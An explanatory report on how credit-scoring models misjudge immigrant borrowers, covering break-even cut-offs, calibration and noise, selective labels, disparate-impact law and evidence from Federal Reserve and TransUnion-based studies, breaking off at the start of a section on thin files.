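# Bias in the credit scoring of immigrant loan applicants and its cost to lenders

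## How lenders predict default and how the predictions go wrong

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender, or a company that sells scores to lenders, uses records of past loans to find which traits went with repayment and which went with default, the failure to repay as agreed. Software called a default-risk model applies these patterns to new applicants and gives each a credit score, a number used to rank them by estimated risk. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these scores to decide whom to accept, how much to lend and at what interest rate.

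Much of the information lenders use to predict default comes from credit bureaus, which keep a file on each person's borrowing and repayment in one country. The file does not normally follow its owner abroad. Someone who paid off a mortgage in Manila arrives in Chicago with no American file, and lenders there have built their models on people who have one. Lenders therefore reject some newcomers who would have repaid, losing the interest, and lend to others who cannot repay, losing part of the money.

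### From past loans to a decision

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual that American bank examiners use, describes the scoring process from start to finish. The text dates from March 2007. Lenders now use more complex statistics, but the order of the steps is much the same.

The modeller starts with a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 that became good accounts, 1,000 that became bad ones and about 750 that the lender turned down. The sample has to resemble the people whom the lender will score. Banks that lend to subprime customers, meaning people with weak credit records, should not rely on a model developed only on customers with strong records, because the two groups differ too much. The same reasoning applies when a lender scores newcomers with a model developed on long-term residents.

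The lender next defines a bad account. For customers with strong records, the usual marks are a payment at least 90 days late, a debt that the lender has written off, or an adverse public record such as a bankruptcy. This definition is a convention, and the one a bank uses for scoring need not match the one it uses in its accounting. The 90-day threshold is common, and appears for instance in the public dataset of 150,000 borrowers that *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) used to build two example scorecards.

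The modeller then looks for variables that separate good accounts from bad, often starting with hundreds and keeping a few. The FDIC lists the common ones: past credit performance, current debt, how long the person has used credit, recent attempts to get new credit, time at the present address, time with the current employer, type of residence and occupation. An immigrant who arrived last year will do badly on at least the three that measure length of time, however reliably they repay.

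To turn the variables into a probability, many lenders use logistic regression. It treats the logarithm of the odds of default as a sum:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance of default, each *x* is a variable and each *b* is a weight fitted to the past loans. Because the terms are added together, the modeller can rescale them into points on a card. If every 20 points double the odds of default, an applicant whose score is 40 points worse has four times the odds. Machine-learning models drop the sum and let the effect of one variable depend on others, which usually makes the prediction more accurate but harder to explain.

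A credit score only ranks people. The FICO score, the best-known one in the United States, ranks consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months, but it does not establish how likely that is at a particular bank. Calibration matches scores to the default rates that actually follow. In the FDIC's example, a certain score corresponds to one bad account in 20 on a credit bureau's chart, but the bank finds five in 20 and has to adjust.

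Finally, the lender sets a cut-off, the estimated risk above which it refuses a loan. It may set different cut-offs for different populations, or send borderline cases to a human reviewer.

### The break-even risk

Where should the cut-off lie? Suppose that a loan brings the lender a gain *G* if the borrower repays and a loss *L* if the borrower defaults. Refusing earns nothing. Lending is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

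(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *G* > *p* × (*G* + *L*), and so the lender should accept anyone for whom

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The formula leaves out running costs, repeat business and any dislike of risk, but it is the core of the decision. The gain is mostly interest. The loss depends on how much the borrower still owed and how much of that the lender recovers, and the amount recovered has a large effect on the cut-off. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) values its models on a typical small loan of $375 at 17.33%, which earns about $65. If a defaulter pays back nothing, the lender loses $375 and the cut-off is 14.8%. If the lender recovers half of what the defaulter owes, it loses only about $155 and the cut-off rises to 29.5%. So lenders with different recovery rates can reach opposite decisions on the same applicant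 without either being wrong.

In an invented example, a lender gains $100 on a $1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses $600 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even at a default risk of 100 / 700, or 14.3%, and uses that as its cut-off. A thousand newcomers apply. The model has almost no data on them and gives each a risk of 16%, so the lender refuses them all. In fact, 600 of them have a risk of 5% and 400 have a risk of 25%, so their average risk is 13%, which is below the cut-off.

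| Policy | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Lend to all | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | $9,000 |
| Lend only to the 600 safer applicants | 600 | 570 | 30 | $39,000 |

The lender expects to make 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $600 = $65 on each safer applicant and to lose $75 on each riskier one (0.75 × $100 − 0.25 × $600 = −$75). It is right to turn down all 400 riskier applicants, even though 300 of them would have repaid, because it cannot know which 300. Refusing someone who would have repaid is an error in hindsight, but it is the model's error only if better use of the facts would have put that person's predicted risk under the cut-off.

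### Calibration and noise

The model in the example gives the newcomers an average default risk of 16% when 13% of them would default, so it is badly calibrated for this group. A model is calibrated by group if, in each group, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of default do default, and likewise at every other level of risk. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, write the same condition in terms of repayment.

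Suppose the lender notices the error and corrects it. Every newcomer now gets a predicted default risk of 13%, which is perfectly calibrated and under the cut-off, so the lender accepts all 1,000. Profit rises from nothing to $9,000, even though 400 of the newcomers are bad risks who cost the lender $30,000. The remaining problem is noise, the imprecision that makes good and bad risks look alike even when the group's average is right. Of the $39,000 that the lender was missing, $9,000 came from the wrong average and $30,000 from noise.

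Noise alone can also cause the entire loss. If the group instead had 500 safer and 500 riskier applicants, its true average default rate would be 15%. A model that predicts 15% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated. Lending to the whole group would lose $5,000, so the lender would be right, given that information, to refuse everyone. But it would forgo the $32,500 it could have earned from the safer half, a loss that checking only calibration would not reveal.

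If a lender's average prediction for immigrants is wrong, it can correct the error arithmetically once it knows the group's true default rate. To reduce noise in its predictions for individuals, it needs information that distinguishes one immigrant from another.

Accepted immigrants may default less often than accepted natives even when the lender holds both groups to the same standard, so comparing the default rates of accepted borrowers is not a reliable test for bias. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues explain why in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and accepts everyone whose risk of default is under 10%. If most accepted borrowers in one group have a risk near 2% and most in another have a risk near 8%, the second group will default about four times as often, though the lender has applied one standard to both. A test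 of the standard has to look at marginal applicants, those so close to the cut-off that a slightly stricter or more lenient lender would decide differently. An average over all borrowers mixes them with people whom any lender would accept.

### How error enters

**Missing local history.** *Hidden Tails* (2026), a statistical paper that uses the records of the American online lender LendingClub, follows the common method of filling a missing number with the median of the training data and adding a flag to mark the gap. A newcomer then gets the same typical value and the same adjustment for the flag as everyone else with that gap, whatever the reason for it. This is how 1,000 people come to have the same estimate. Lenders usually hold everyone to one threshold regardless of how much information supports the estimate, according to Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without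 sacrificing performance*, which describes a method that sets separate thresholds by the completeness of people's financial histories. The method needs no retraining and can help where scores within the thin-file group still carry some information. In the example above they carry none, and raising the newcomers' threshold to 17% would produce the same $9,000 as correcting the average.

A proxy is a permitted variable that partly stands in for a forbidden one. Length of credit history partly stands in for age, so a forty-year-old who has just arrived in the country can resemble a twenty-year-old who has just started borrowing in the data a model uses. A postcode can stand in for ethnic origin. Economists speak of statistical discrimination when a firm that cannot observe an individual's creditworthiness relies on the average of the person's group, or on variables that correlate with both creditworthiness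 and the group. Proxies are hard to remove because a variable can predict default partly through the forbidden trait and partly for legitimate reasons. Inspecting variables one at a time does not always help. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes how a flexible model can combine several innocuous variables into a good guess at group membership. In the paper's tests on retail borrowers, which compared women with men and did not examine immigrants, most models that left out gender passed as fair, but some of the highly non-linear ones still failed.

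Lenders see repayment only from the people they lent to, a problem called selective labels. The 2012 LendingClub records that *Hidden Tails* assembled cover 390,644 applications and 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. No one knows whether the other 337,277 applicants, 86% of the total, would have defaulted. LendingClub also recorded scores and loan amounts differently for accepted and refused applicants, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Bail decisions have the same problem, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one learns what he would have done on release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main illustration and cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

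Lenders can rarely measure how much the default rate of accepted customers differs from that of all applicants, because doing so means lending to people whom the model would refuse. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of them fell at least three months behind, against 39% of the customers Monedo had accepted through its usual process. Monedo's selection did reduce defaults, but a lender that judged its model by accepted customers alone would expect far too few. The same researchers simulated a lender that approved applicants and retrained its model over 500 rounds. The accepted loans suggested a default rate of about 1.4% among applicants the model would choose, while a representative sample of applicants gave about 21%.

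These results concern applicants in general, whose risk the models tend to underestimate. When a lender refuses newcomers as a group, its model can instead overestimate their risk, and that error lasts because the lender never sees whether they would have repaid. If the lender refuses the 1,000 people at 16%, next year's data will contain none of them, and retraining will give no reason to change the estimate. If the model had put their risk too low, the lender would have made the loans, counted the defaults and corrected the figure.

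Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this feedback loop on data from Taiwanese card customers, a Chinese peer-to-peer lender and LendingClub. Their artificial bank trained a model on a random sample of clients, then repeatedly accepted only new applicants the model predicted would repay and retrained on the enlarged pool. For comparison, they trained an ideal model that also used the outcomes of refused applicants. The bank's model lost accuracy in nearly every setting, but its recall, the share of people who would repay that the model correctly identifies, rose steadily when calculated from the bank's records. Refused applicants never enter those records, so the count of wrongly refused people stays the same while the count of repaid loans grows, and a manager watching recall would conclude that the system was improving.

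Lenders can estimate whether refused applicants would have defaulted, a practice called reject inference, but credit modellers disagree about its value. *Reject Inference* (2025), an abstract from the University of Edinburgh's credit research centre, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance while others see moderate gains. The Monedo data allow a test because the outcomes in the random sample are known. When Kozodoi and colleagues ignored refused applicants, 23.9% of the applicants a model would accept defaulted. The best method they tried, one of their own, lowered this to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter gave the worst result, 31.4%, and two much more elaborate methods gave just over 30%. They conclude that guessing outcomes has modest potential for training a model, and that refused applicants are more useful for evaluating one, which they estimate improves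 profit by about eight percent in decisions on how many people to accept.

Statisticians can sometimes fill in the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants using a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but had no influence on who got a loan once repayment and the other recorded facts are taken into account. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) looked for one in a published credit-scoring study and in a much larger second application, and found no usable candidate in either. He argues that this was inevitable because a competent lender already uses whatever predicts repayment to decide who gets a loan, which rules those variables out.

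The remaining option is to lend at random to some of the people whom the model would refuse. The FDIC chapter calls this prohibitively expensive if the only aim is a better model, and for many groups it may be. In the invented example, the cost is low. If newcomers default at the 16% rate that the model pessimistically predicts, each loan has an expected cost of $12, so 100 loans cost $1,200. But 100 loans give the true default rate only to within six or seven percentage points either way, which is not precise enough to tell 13% from 16%. A thousand loans narrow the margin to about two points and cost $12,000 at the same predicted rate. A small immigrant community may not send one lender a thousand applicants in a year.

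Predictions can also go wrong because the outcome being predicted is poorly chosen. Default is only a stand-in for what the lender cares about. A borrower who falls 90 days behind and then pays everything with interest counts as bad, as does one who never pays a cent. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann assume, following earlier research, that the lender loses nothing in the end in 55% of defaults. Some lenders predict early default, which is even further from profit. Comparing models by plain accuracy can also favour the less profitable one. Lending to all 1,000 newcomers is right 87% of the time, because 870 repay. Lending only to the 600 safer ones is right 67% of the time (570 repayments, and 100 refused applicants who would have defaulted) but earns more than four times as much. Better measures reduce this problem without removing it. Across seven credit datasets, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann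 found a correlation of 0.80 between ranking models by profit and ranking them by a standard measure of how well a score separates good payers from bad.

**Fixed refusal rules.** Many lenders refuse some applicants whatever their score. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants with a county court judgment, a British court's order to pay a debt, whom a lender may refuse by hand even when the score favours them. A lender can apply a similar rule to immigration status. Sometimes the rule rests on knowledge that the model lacks. But improving the model won't change the decision for anyone the rule excludes, and since none of them gets a loan, the lender collects no evidence on whether the rule was right. If the rule excluded every newcomer in the example, the lender would earn nothing from them even with a perfect model.

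### Discrimination and the three meanings of "foreign"

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or national origin, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and a model that uses national origin as a variable is a clear example. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. American credit rules have called the test for it the "effects test". A scoring rule that gives points for a long local credit history applies to everyone alike, so on its face it raises only the question of disparate impact.

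Coots and colleagues describe how disparate impact claims work in American courts. The plaintiff first has to name a specific policy and show that it produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the policy is necessary to a legitimate aim, and in lending the courts have accepted only creditworthiness as that aim. A lender that defends a variable as a measure of creditworthiness needs it to measure creditworthiness in the group that complains, so calibration and noise matter here as much as they do for profit. A law can also forbid disparate treatment but not disparate impact.

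For immigrants it also matters which trait the law protects. National origin is the country that a person or their ancestors came from. Citizenship is legal membership of a state, which a person can acquire. Immigration status is the legal right to stay and work in a country, and it can be permanent, temporary or absent. Three people born in São Paulo who now live in Boston share a national origin, even if one is a naturalised American citizen, one is a permanent resident and one is a student on a visa. A lender that accepts only citizens would refuse the permanent resident and the student, while a lender that excludes temporary status would refuse only the student. Neither policy mentions Brazil, so neither is on its face disparate treatment by national origin. Both still fall harder on Brazilians than on families who have lived in Massachusetts for generations, so a Brazilian applicant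 might claim disparate impact. Whether the refusals also count as disparate treatment depends on whether the law in force protects citizenship or immigration status in its own right.

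## How American credit scores rate immigrants: two studies of credit files

American credit files usually record a date of birth but never a country of birth, and federal law generally stops lenders from collecting demographic details except on mortgage applications. Credit bureaus and lenders therefore cannot tell from their own files whether a given score indicates the same risk for immigrants as for other borrowers. Two research teams tested this by linking credit files to information from the Social Security Administration, the agency that issues the number Americans use for work, tax and credit. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did so for Congress in 2007, and three economists did so in 2025 with a much larger sample. In both studies, immigrants repaid better than other people with the same score. In the later study, immigrants also had higher scores than natives of the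 same age, but still had fewer car loans and mortgages.

### The Federal Reserve's study of 2003 and 2004

The Federal Reserve Board wrote its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) because Congress had asked, in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003, whether credit scoring, or particular variables within it, worked against the groups that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects. That act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, covers national origin as well as race, sex, age and several other traits.

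The Federal Reserve Board already held a nationally representative sample of 301,536 anonymous credit records, which TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, had drawn on 30 June 2003. TransUnion drew the same people's records again on 31 December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied their age, sex, race or ethnicity and national origin from applications for Social Security cards. Board staff could then compare a person's June 2003 score with whether that person fell seriously behind over the next 18 months, which usually meant a payment at least 90 days late on any account. A narrower measure counted only accounts opened between July and December 2003, so that the score could not already reflect how people had repaid them.

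Staff compared three scores. The data included two of them, TransUnion's own TransRisk score and VantageScore, which the three bureaus developed jointly. Both formulas are secret, so staff could not remove a variable and see whose scores changed. They therefore built a third model using fixed rules that imitated industry practice. It used 19 of the 312 variables that TransUnion supplied, and it had separate scorecards for thin files, for files with no serious lapse ("clean" files) and for files with at least one. It predicted default about as well as other general-purpose scores. To make the three scores comparable, staff converted each one to a rank from 1 to 100, where 50 is the middle of the population.

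Foreign-born people had almost the same distribution of credit scores as everyone else, but at a given score they fell seriously behind on payments less often than the population at large. The difference was largest for recent immigrants, and it remained after Federal Reserve Board staff controlled for other demographic traits and for income estimated from where people lived. The Board concluded that recent immigrants had "somewhat lower" scores than their repayment justified. Scores that are too low lead lenders to refuse people who would have been profitable customers.

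For some other groups the error was in the opposite direction. Black borrowers, single people and residents of poor neighbourhoods fell behind more often than others with the same scores, so the result for immigrants does not apply to minorities in general. Immigrants' scores may also differ widely by country of origin, even though their overall distribution looks ordinary, because average ranks were 54.8 for Asians and 38.2 for Hispanics, and both groups include many immigrants.

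The evidence has weak points. Eighteen months is a short window by industry standards, 2003 and 2004 were good years for borrowers, and staff had no data on individual income, wealth or employment. Credit files also show repayment only for people who got credit, a problem known as selective labels. If lenders distrust short files and, among newcomers with a given score, accept only those with a good salary, the accepted newcomers will repay better than their score predicts, even if the score is right about newcomers as a whole. Lenders do look at facts outside the credit file, so this selection may explain some of the immigrants' better-than-predicted repayment.

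### Length of credit history as a proxy for age

The Federal Reserve Board traced the low scores of recent immigrants to their short credit files, which resemble those of young people. Young people repay worse than average and have lower scores. The mean rank was 34.3 for people under 30 and 68.1 for people aged 62 or over. Scoring models therefore assign recent immigrants of any age part of the risk estimated for young people.

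To measure each variable's effect, staff removed the variables one at a time, refitted the model and compared the scores. The average score of most groups moved by a point or less, because credit variables overlap and the remaining ones made up for the missing one. The exception was on the scorecard for clean files, where removing the average age of a person's accounts raised the average score of recent immigrants by 6.7 points and that of people under 30 by 5.4. On this scale, a gain of 6.7 points means overtaking nearly seven people in every hundred. The change also closed about a quarter of the gap on that scorecard between the under-30s and people aged 62 or over.

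A lender that dropped length of credit history to help immigrants would sort all of its customers less accurately, because the variable predicts repayment well even among people of similar age. The change would also raise the scores of some young natives whose repayment did not justify it.

Staff then tried to remove only the part of the length-of-history variable that stood in for age. One version kept the same variables but estimated their weights using only people aged 40 or over, to exclude any effect of youth. Another used everyone but gave each age group its own starting level, so that no other variable had to stand in for age. The weight on length of history grew, though it should have shrunk to almost nothing if the variable were only a proxy for age. Scores fell for recent immigrants and people under 30 and rose for older people. According to a note in the published text, the Federal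 Reserve Board corrected the sentence stating this result on 23 August 2007. The note does not give the earlier wording, but in the report's longer discussion the scores move in the same directions as in the corrected sentence.

It may seem odd that removing the influence of age made a short file count for more. In a simple linear model that leaves age out, the weight on a year of credit history comes to

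*b* + *c* × *d*

Here *b* is the effect of an extra year of history among people of the same age, *c* is the effect of an extra year of age among people with otherwise identical files, and *d* is how many years older people are, on average, for each extra year of history. Suppose that *b* is 10 points, *c* is −2 and *d* is 1. An extra year of history then adds 8 points in a model that ignores age and 10 in a model that accounts for it. The Board's result fits this pattern, and would follow if older people repaid slightly worse than younger people with otherwise identical files. Older people repay better overall, but the rest of the file already reflects that.

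The two simple repairs have opposite effects on immigrants' scores, and neither distinguishes recent immigrants from people who are new to credit. Deleting the variable raises immigrants' scores but makes the model less accurate for everyone. Removing its age component keeps most of the accuracy, and the Board offered this as the better way to deal with the disadvantage to older people, but it lowers recent immigrants' scores further below what their repayment would justify.

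A scoring model could distinguish some recent immigrants from young natives by using date of birth together with the length of the credit file. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a model to use age as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The model could then score a two-year-old file differently for a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old. But some 45-year-olds with short files are natives who had stayed out of the credit system, and if they repay badly, newcomers of the same age would get lower scores too. The Federal Reserve Board suggested adding rent and other regular payments to credit files, along with credit records from immigrants' home countries.

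Staff repeated the exercise for race, fitting a version of the model to non-Hispanic white people only. Scores for racial and ethnic groups barely changed. The only sign of an effect was that recent immigrants scored slightly higher than under the ordinary model, but the foreign-born as a whole did not.

These tests bear on the law of disparate impact, although the Federal Reserve Board distinguished its statistical idea of a "differential effect" from the legal concept. A lender can usually justify the variables in a well-built model. It is more open to a legal challenge if a variable predicts repayment mainly because it stands in for a protected group, or if another model would serve the business as well with less harm. Length of credit history still predicts repayment once the model accounts for age, so a claim that it is merely a proxy for age would probably fail. An immigrant challenging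 the use of this variable would do better to point to a workable alternative.

### Finding immigrants by the date of their Social Security number

The 2007 study followed people for 18 months, too short a time to show what happens as an immigrant's file grows. *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) used monthly data from July 2000 to December 2024 on a ten per cent sample of TransUnion's files. TransUnion had removed the Social Security numbers, and nothing in the sample marked anyone as an immigrant.

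The economists inferred who was an immigrant from Social Security numbers. Until mid-2011 the Social Security Administration issued these nine-digit numbers in sequence. The first three digits stood for an area and the next two for a block within it, and the agency used up one block before opening the next. The dates when each block was issued are public, so the first five digits give the approximate year of issue. Americans born in the 1970s and 1980s mostly got their number at birth or in childhood, so someone who got one at 21 or later is very probably an immigrant, and the year of issue roughly indicates the year of arrival. The economists made a table matching five-digit prefixes to years and sent it to TransUnion, which returned only the year for each anonymous person.

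The sample excludes files with no Social Security number and people the method might misclassify. It contains 18.57 million people, of whom 2.09 million, or 11.3%, counted as immigrants. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey gives 10.2% for the same birth years and the same age threshold of 21. Most of the results come from a narrower group of 6.12 million people born between 1975 and 1987, including 344,261 immigrants who got their numbers between the ages of 21 and 29. Below, "natives" means the people in this group who had a number before they turned 21.

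### Higher scores that are still too low

At 30, the immigrants had an average VantageScore of 660.7, on a scale from 300 to 850, and the natives 626.1. Some of that gap reflects where people live. Compared with natives born in the same year whose files began in the same postcode, the immigrants scored 27 points higher at 30 and 33 points higher at 40. The lead was larger for people who arrived later in their twenties. Cookson and colleagues' estimates imply a lead at age 30 of about 21 points for someone who arrived at 21 and 37 points for someone who arrived at 29. In a March 2025 draft, they found that immigrants already led by 20 to 35 points on entry to the credit market.

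A short credit history should lower a score, since length of history makes up about 15% of a FICO score and 20% of a VantageScore. The immigrants offset this by using a smaller share of their card limits and by having a smaller share of people seriously behind on a payment at every age from 21 to 40.

Cookson and colleagues tested whether immigrants' scores were high enough, using a method from *Credit Access in the United States*, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper about differences by race, class and home town. They compared immigrants and natives who had the same score at 30 and lived in the same postcode, and measured the share of each group that had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt by age 37. The table gives the natives' rate in each score band and how much higher or lower the immigrants' rate was.

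| VantageScore at 30 | Natives at least 90 days behind by 37 | Immigrants' difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 45.5% | −2.9 |
| 601 to 660 | 26.2% | −3.5 |
| 661 to 720 | 13.1% | −1.5 |
| 721 to 780 | 4.5% | no clear difference |
| 781 and above | 1.6% | no clear difference |

Immigrants and natives with good scores repaid alike. At lower scores, where lenders are more likely to hesitate, immigrants repaid better than their scores implied. The size of this error in points can only be estimated roughly. Between the score bands centred on 630 and 690, the native rate falls by 13 percentage points, or a little over a fifth of a percentage point per point of score. At that slope, a difference of 3.5 percentage points corresponds to about 16 points of score, so an immigrant with a score of 630 repaid about as well as a native with 646.

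The Federal Reserve's finding that immigrants' scores are too low for their repayment does not conflict with the later finding that their scores are higher than natives'. The first finding compares immigrants with natives who have the same score, while the second compares the two groups' average scores. Suppose that natives have a true default risk of 20% and a score that implies 20%, while immigrants have a true risk of 12% and a score that implies 15%. The immigrants' score is better than the natives' but still overstates their risk. The hypothetical lender of the previous section, which breaks even at 14.3%, would refuse these immigrants at 15% although it would earn an average of $16 per loan (0.88 × $100 − 0.12 × $600).

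The studies also differ in whom they compare. The Federal Reserve compared all foreign-born people with the whole population, across all ages, and found similar scores. Cookson and colleagues matched people by birth year and postcode, and the immigrants in their study had all arrived as adults and had Social Security numbers.

Some of the difference in late payment may have other causes. By 37 the immigrants had taken out fewer car loans and mortgages, so they had fewer payments to miss. Some had also left the country. Immigrants were 7.5 percentage points less likely than natives to have a credit score in 2024, and people who leave have fewer years in which to fall behind on an American debt. The Federal Reserve's narrower measure is less affected by the difference in borrowing because it covers only newly opened accounts. TransUnion, which helped to create VantageScore, had the right to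 review the 2025 paper before release, though the finding that the score is too low for immigrants is unfavorable to VantageScore.

### Good scores, fewer loans

Immigrants caught up quickly in getting credit cards. They got their first card at 28 on average, against 24 for natives, but by the end of the data about 94% of both groups had held one. Their credit limits took longer to catch up, since lenders generally raise a limit only after seeing some repayment. People who arrived at 29 did not reach the natives' average total limit until they were 33. This group reached it by holding more cards, and at 40 their limit per card was still the lowest of any immigrant group. By 40, immigrants as a whole had higher total limits than natives, $28,158 against $22,477.

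By age 37, immigrants were still 13 percentage points less likely than natives to have ever had a car loan (77% of natives had) and 7 points less likely to have had a mortgage (45% of natives had). Nearly all of the mortgage gap depended on when immigrants arrived. Cookson and colleagues' estimates imply a gap of about one point for people who arrived at 21 and nearly 16 points for those who arrived at 29. Low credit scores cannot explain these gaps, since the immigrants had higher scores than natives. Among people with the same score at 30, the car loan gap was slightly wider, at almost 15 points.

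Immigrants and natives differ in many ways that a credit file does not record, so the economists also compared immigrants with one another. They paired groups born in the same year who got their Social Security numbers one year apart, for example people born in 1985 who arrived at 21 and at 22. The 68 pairs covered about 400,000 people. The later arrivals were at first much less likely to have had a credit card, but they caught up within two years. Their average card limit was still $1,825 lower two years after they arrived. It took nine years to match that of the earlier arrivals and was $707 higher after thirteen. By then, the later arrivals were still 0.9 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage and 0.5 points less likely to have had a car loan.

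These numbers are small, but they come from a single year's delay, and most of the difference appeared several years after arrival, when people of that age usually buy homes and cars. Cookson and colleagues call this "history dependence". In one version of it, lenders consider the length of a file as well as the score, so a short history counts against a newcomer twice. The economists add that the design cannot prove this. An extra year in the country is also an extra year of American earnings and job history, and it may put a person a year further along in settling down. Mortgage lenders also rely on verified income, savings and the size of the deposit, none of which is in the credit file.

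### Whether immigrants want less credit

The gaps might also exist because immigrants do not want the loans. Credit files contain a rough measure of demand, because each application normally leaves an inquiry, a record that a lender asked to see the file. By that measure, immigrants in their twenties wanted more credit than natives. In their thirties they applied slightly less often, which could mean that they wanted less credit or that earlier refusals had discouraged them.

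Cookson and colleagues used the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the Federal Reserve's national survey of household finances, to study attitudes toward borrowing. About 80% of natives said it was all right for someone like them to borrow to buy a car. Immigrants of similar income and education were 15 percentage points less likely to agree. They were also 7 points less likely to own a car and about 14 points less likely to own a home. The survey data showed no clear sign that immigrants dislike borrowing in general, and the survey had no equivalent question about mortgages.

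In a September 2025 draft, Cookson and colleagues attributed the gap in car loans to immigrants' aversion to car debt, but by December they said only that tastes may contribute. The later wording suits the data better, because the survey included just 213 immigrants who had arrived as adults. Immigrants' shortfall in car ownership and car loans shrank when the economists accounted for attitudes to car debt, but the sample was too small to tell whether the shrinkage was real.

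The pattern of departures suggests that plans to go home do not explain the mortgage gap well. People who arrived later in their twenties were less likely to leave than people who arrived earlier, yet they had fewer mortgages. The gaps in borrowing also remained when the economists looked only at people still in the files in 2024.

In their March draft, Cookson and colleagues described immigrants as an untapped opportunity for lenders. The repayment figures support that for applicants with middling or low scores, because a lender relying on the score would overestimate their risk. The missing car loans and mortgages are weaker evidence. A lender loses nothing when an immigrant chooses to pay cash for a car, and a lender may refuse a mortgage because the deposit is small. Neither study had data on interest earned or money recovered after default, so neither can be used to estimate lenders'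 losses in dollars.

### Who is missing from the files

The method of Cookson and colleagues works only for people with a Social Security number, so it leaves out immigrants without legal status. It also leaves out people who borrow with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authority issues to people who must file taxes but cannot get a Social Security number. Many legal immigrants start with an ITIN and enter the data only when they get a Social Security number. The Federal Reserve's study probably had the same gap, because it took country of birth from Social Security records.

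The method counts people who arrived as children as natives because they got their Social Security numbers before 21. If they resemble other immigrants, this makes the two groups look more alike than they are. People who arrived at 30 or later make up about 41% of the immigrants in the sample of 18.57 million, but the main results exclude them, and a short credit history is most misleading about age in their files.

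The study covers only immigrants who came to the United States between the mid-1990s and 2011. In the middle of 2011 the Social Security Administration began assigning all nine digits of Social Security numbers at random, so the first five could no longer be used to tell when a number was issued. Immigrants who have arrived since then may differ from those in the study in skills, legal status and country of origin.

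The largest gap in the evidence concerns ITIN holders. Nguyen (2026), writing for the credit bureau Experian in *Uncovering the Hidden Credit Strength of ITIN Borrowers*, calls them reliable and creditworthy and notes that the tax authority has issued more than 27 million ITINs since 1996. Experian sells credit data to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them to serve more people. Its claim agrees with what the two studies found for immigrants with Social Security numbers. But those immigrants had the legal right to work, and a lender cannot assume that people without it will keep their jobs or stay in the country for the length of a loan.

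## Thin credit files and what better data changes

A lender that knew how much American credit scores overstate immigrants' risk could correct the average, but it would still struggle to tell good risks from bad using scores computed from one or two accounts. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this imprecision matters in the American mortgage market. They compared minority applicants with non-minority ones, and low-income applicants with everyone else. They did not study immigrants as a group, but they found that a large part of the problem comes from thin credit files, which almost all new arrivals in a country have.

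Many natives have thin files too. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, report estimates from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that 2.7% of American adults had no credit file in December 2020 and another 9.8% had too little in theirs for a score, about 32 million people in total.

### Measuring a score's precision

Blattner and Nelson linked TransUnion's 2009 to 2017 records on 50 million anonymous people to property records and a marketing database. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low income as the bottom quarter of applicants by the credit bureau's income estimate. They tested the VantageScore 3.0 credit score.

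Their main measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, a score that overstates everyone's risk in a group by the same amount can still have a high AUC within that group. The AUC therefore measures how noisy a score is, not how well calibrated it is.

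To get around the problem of selective labels, Blattner and Nelson tracked how applicants, including refused ones, repaid their other debts. They treated a mortgage lender's inquiry as an application, and assumed a refusal if no new mortgage appeared in the applicant's credit file over the next three quarters. About 91% of the refused applicants had some other loan or card. They counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within 24 months.

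The method has weak points. It counts people who gave up on buying a house as refused. Payments on other debts are also an imperfect guide to mortgage payments. Among approved applicants, for whom both are visible, 42% of those who fell 90 days behind on another debt also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with less than 4% of the rest. Yet about two thirds of those who fell behind on the mortgage had not fallen that far behind on any other debt.

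On this measure, the score had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants. This means the score ranked a random pair of minority applicants wrongly 19.5% of the time, compared with 13.7% for non-minority applicants.

### Thin files or a poor model

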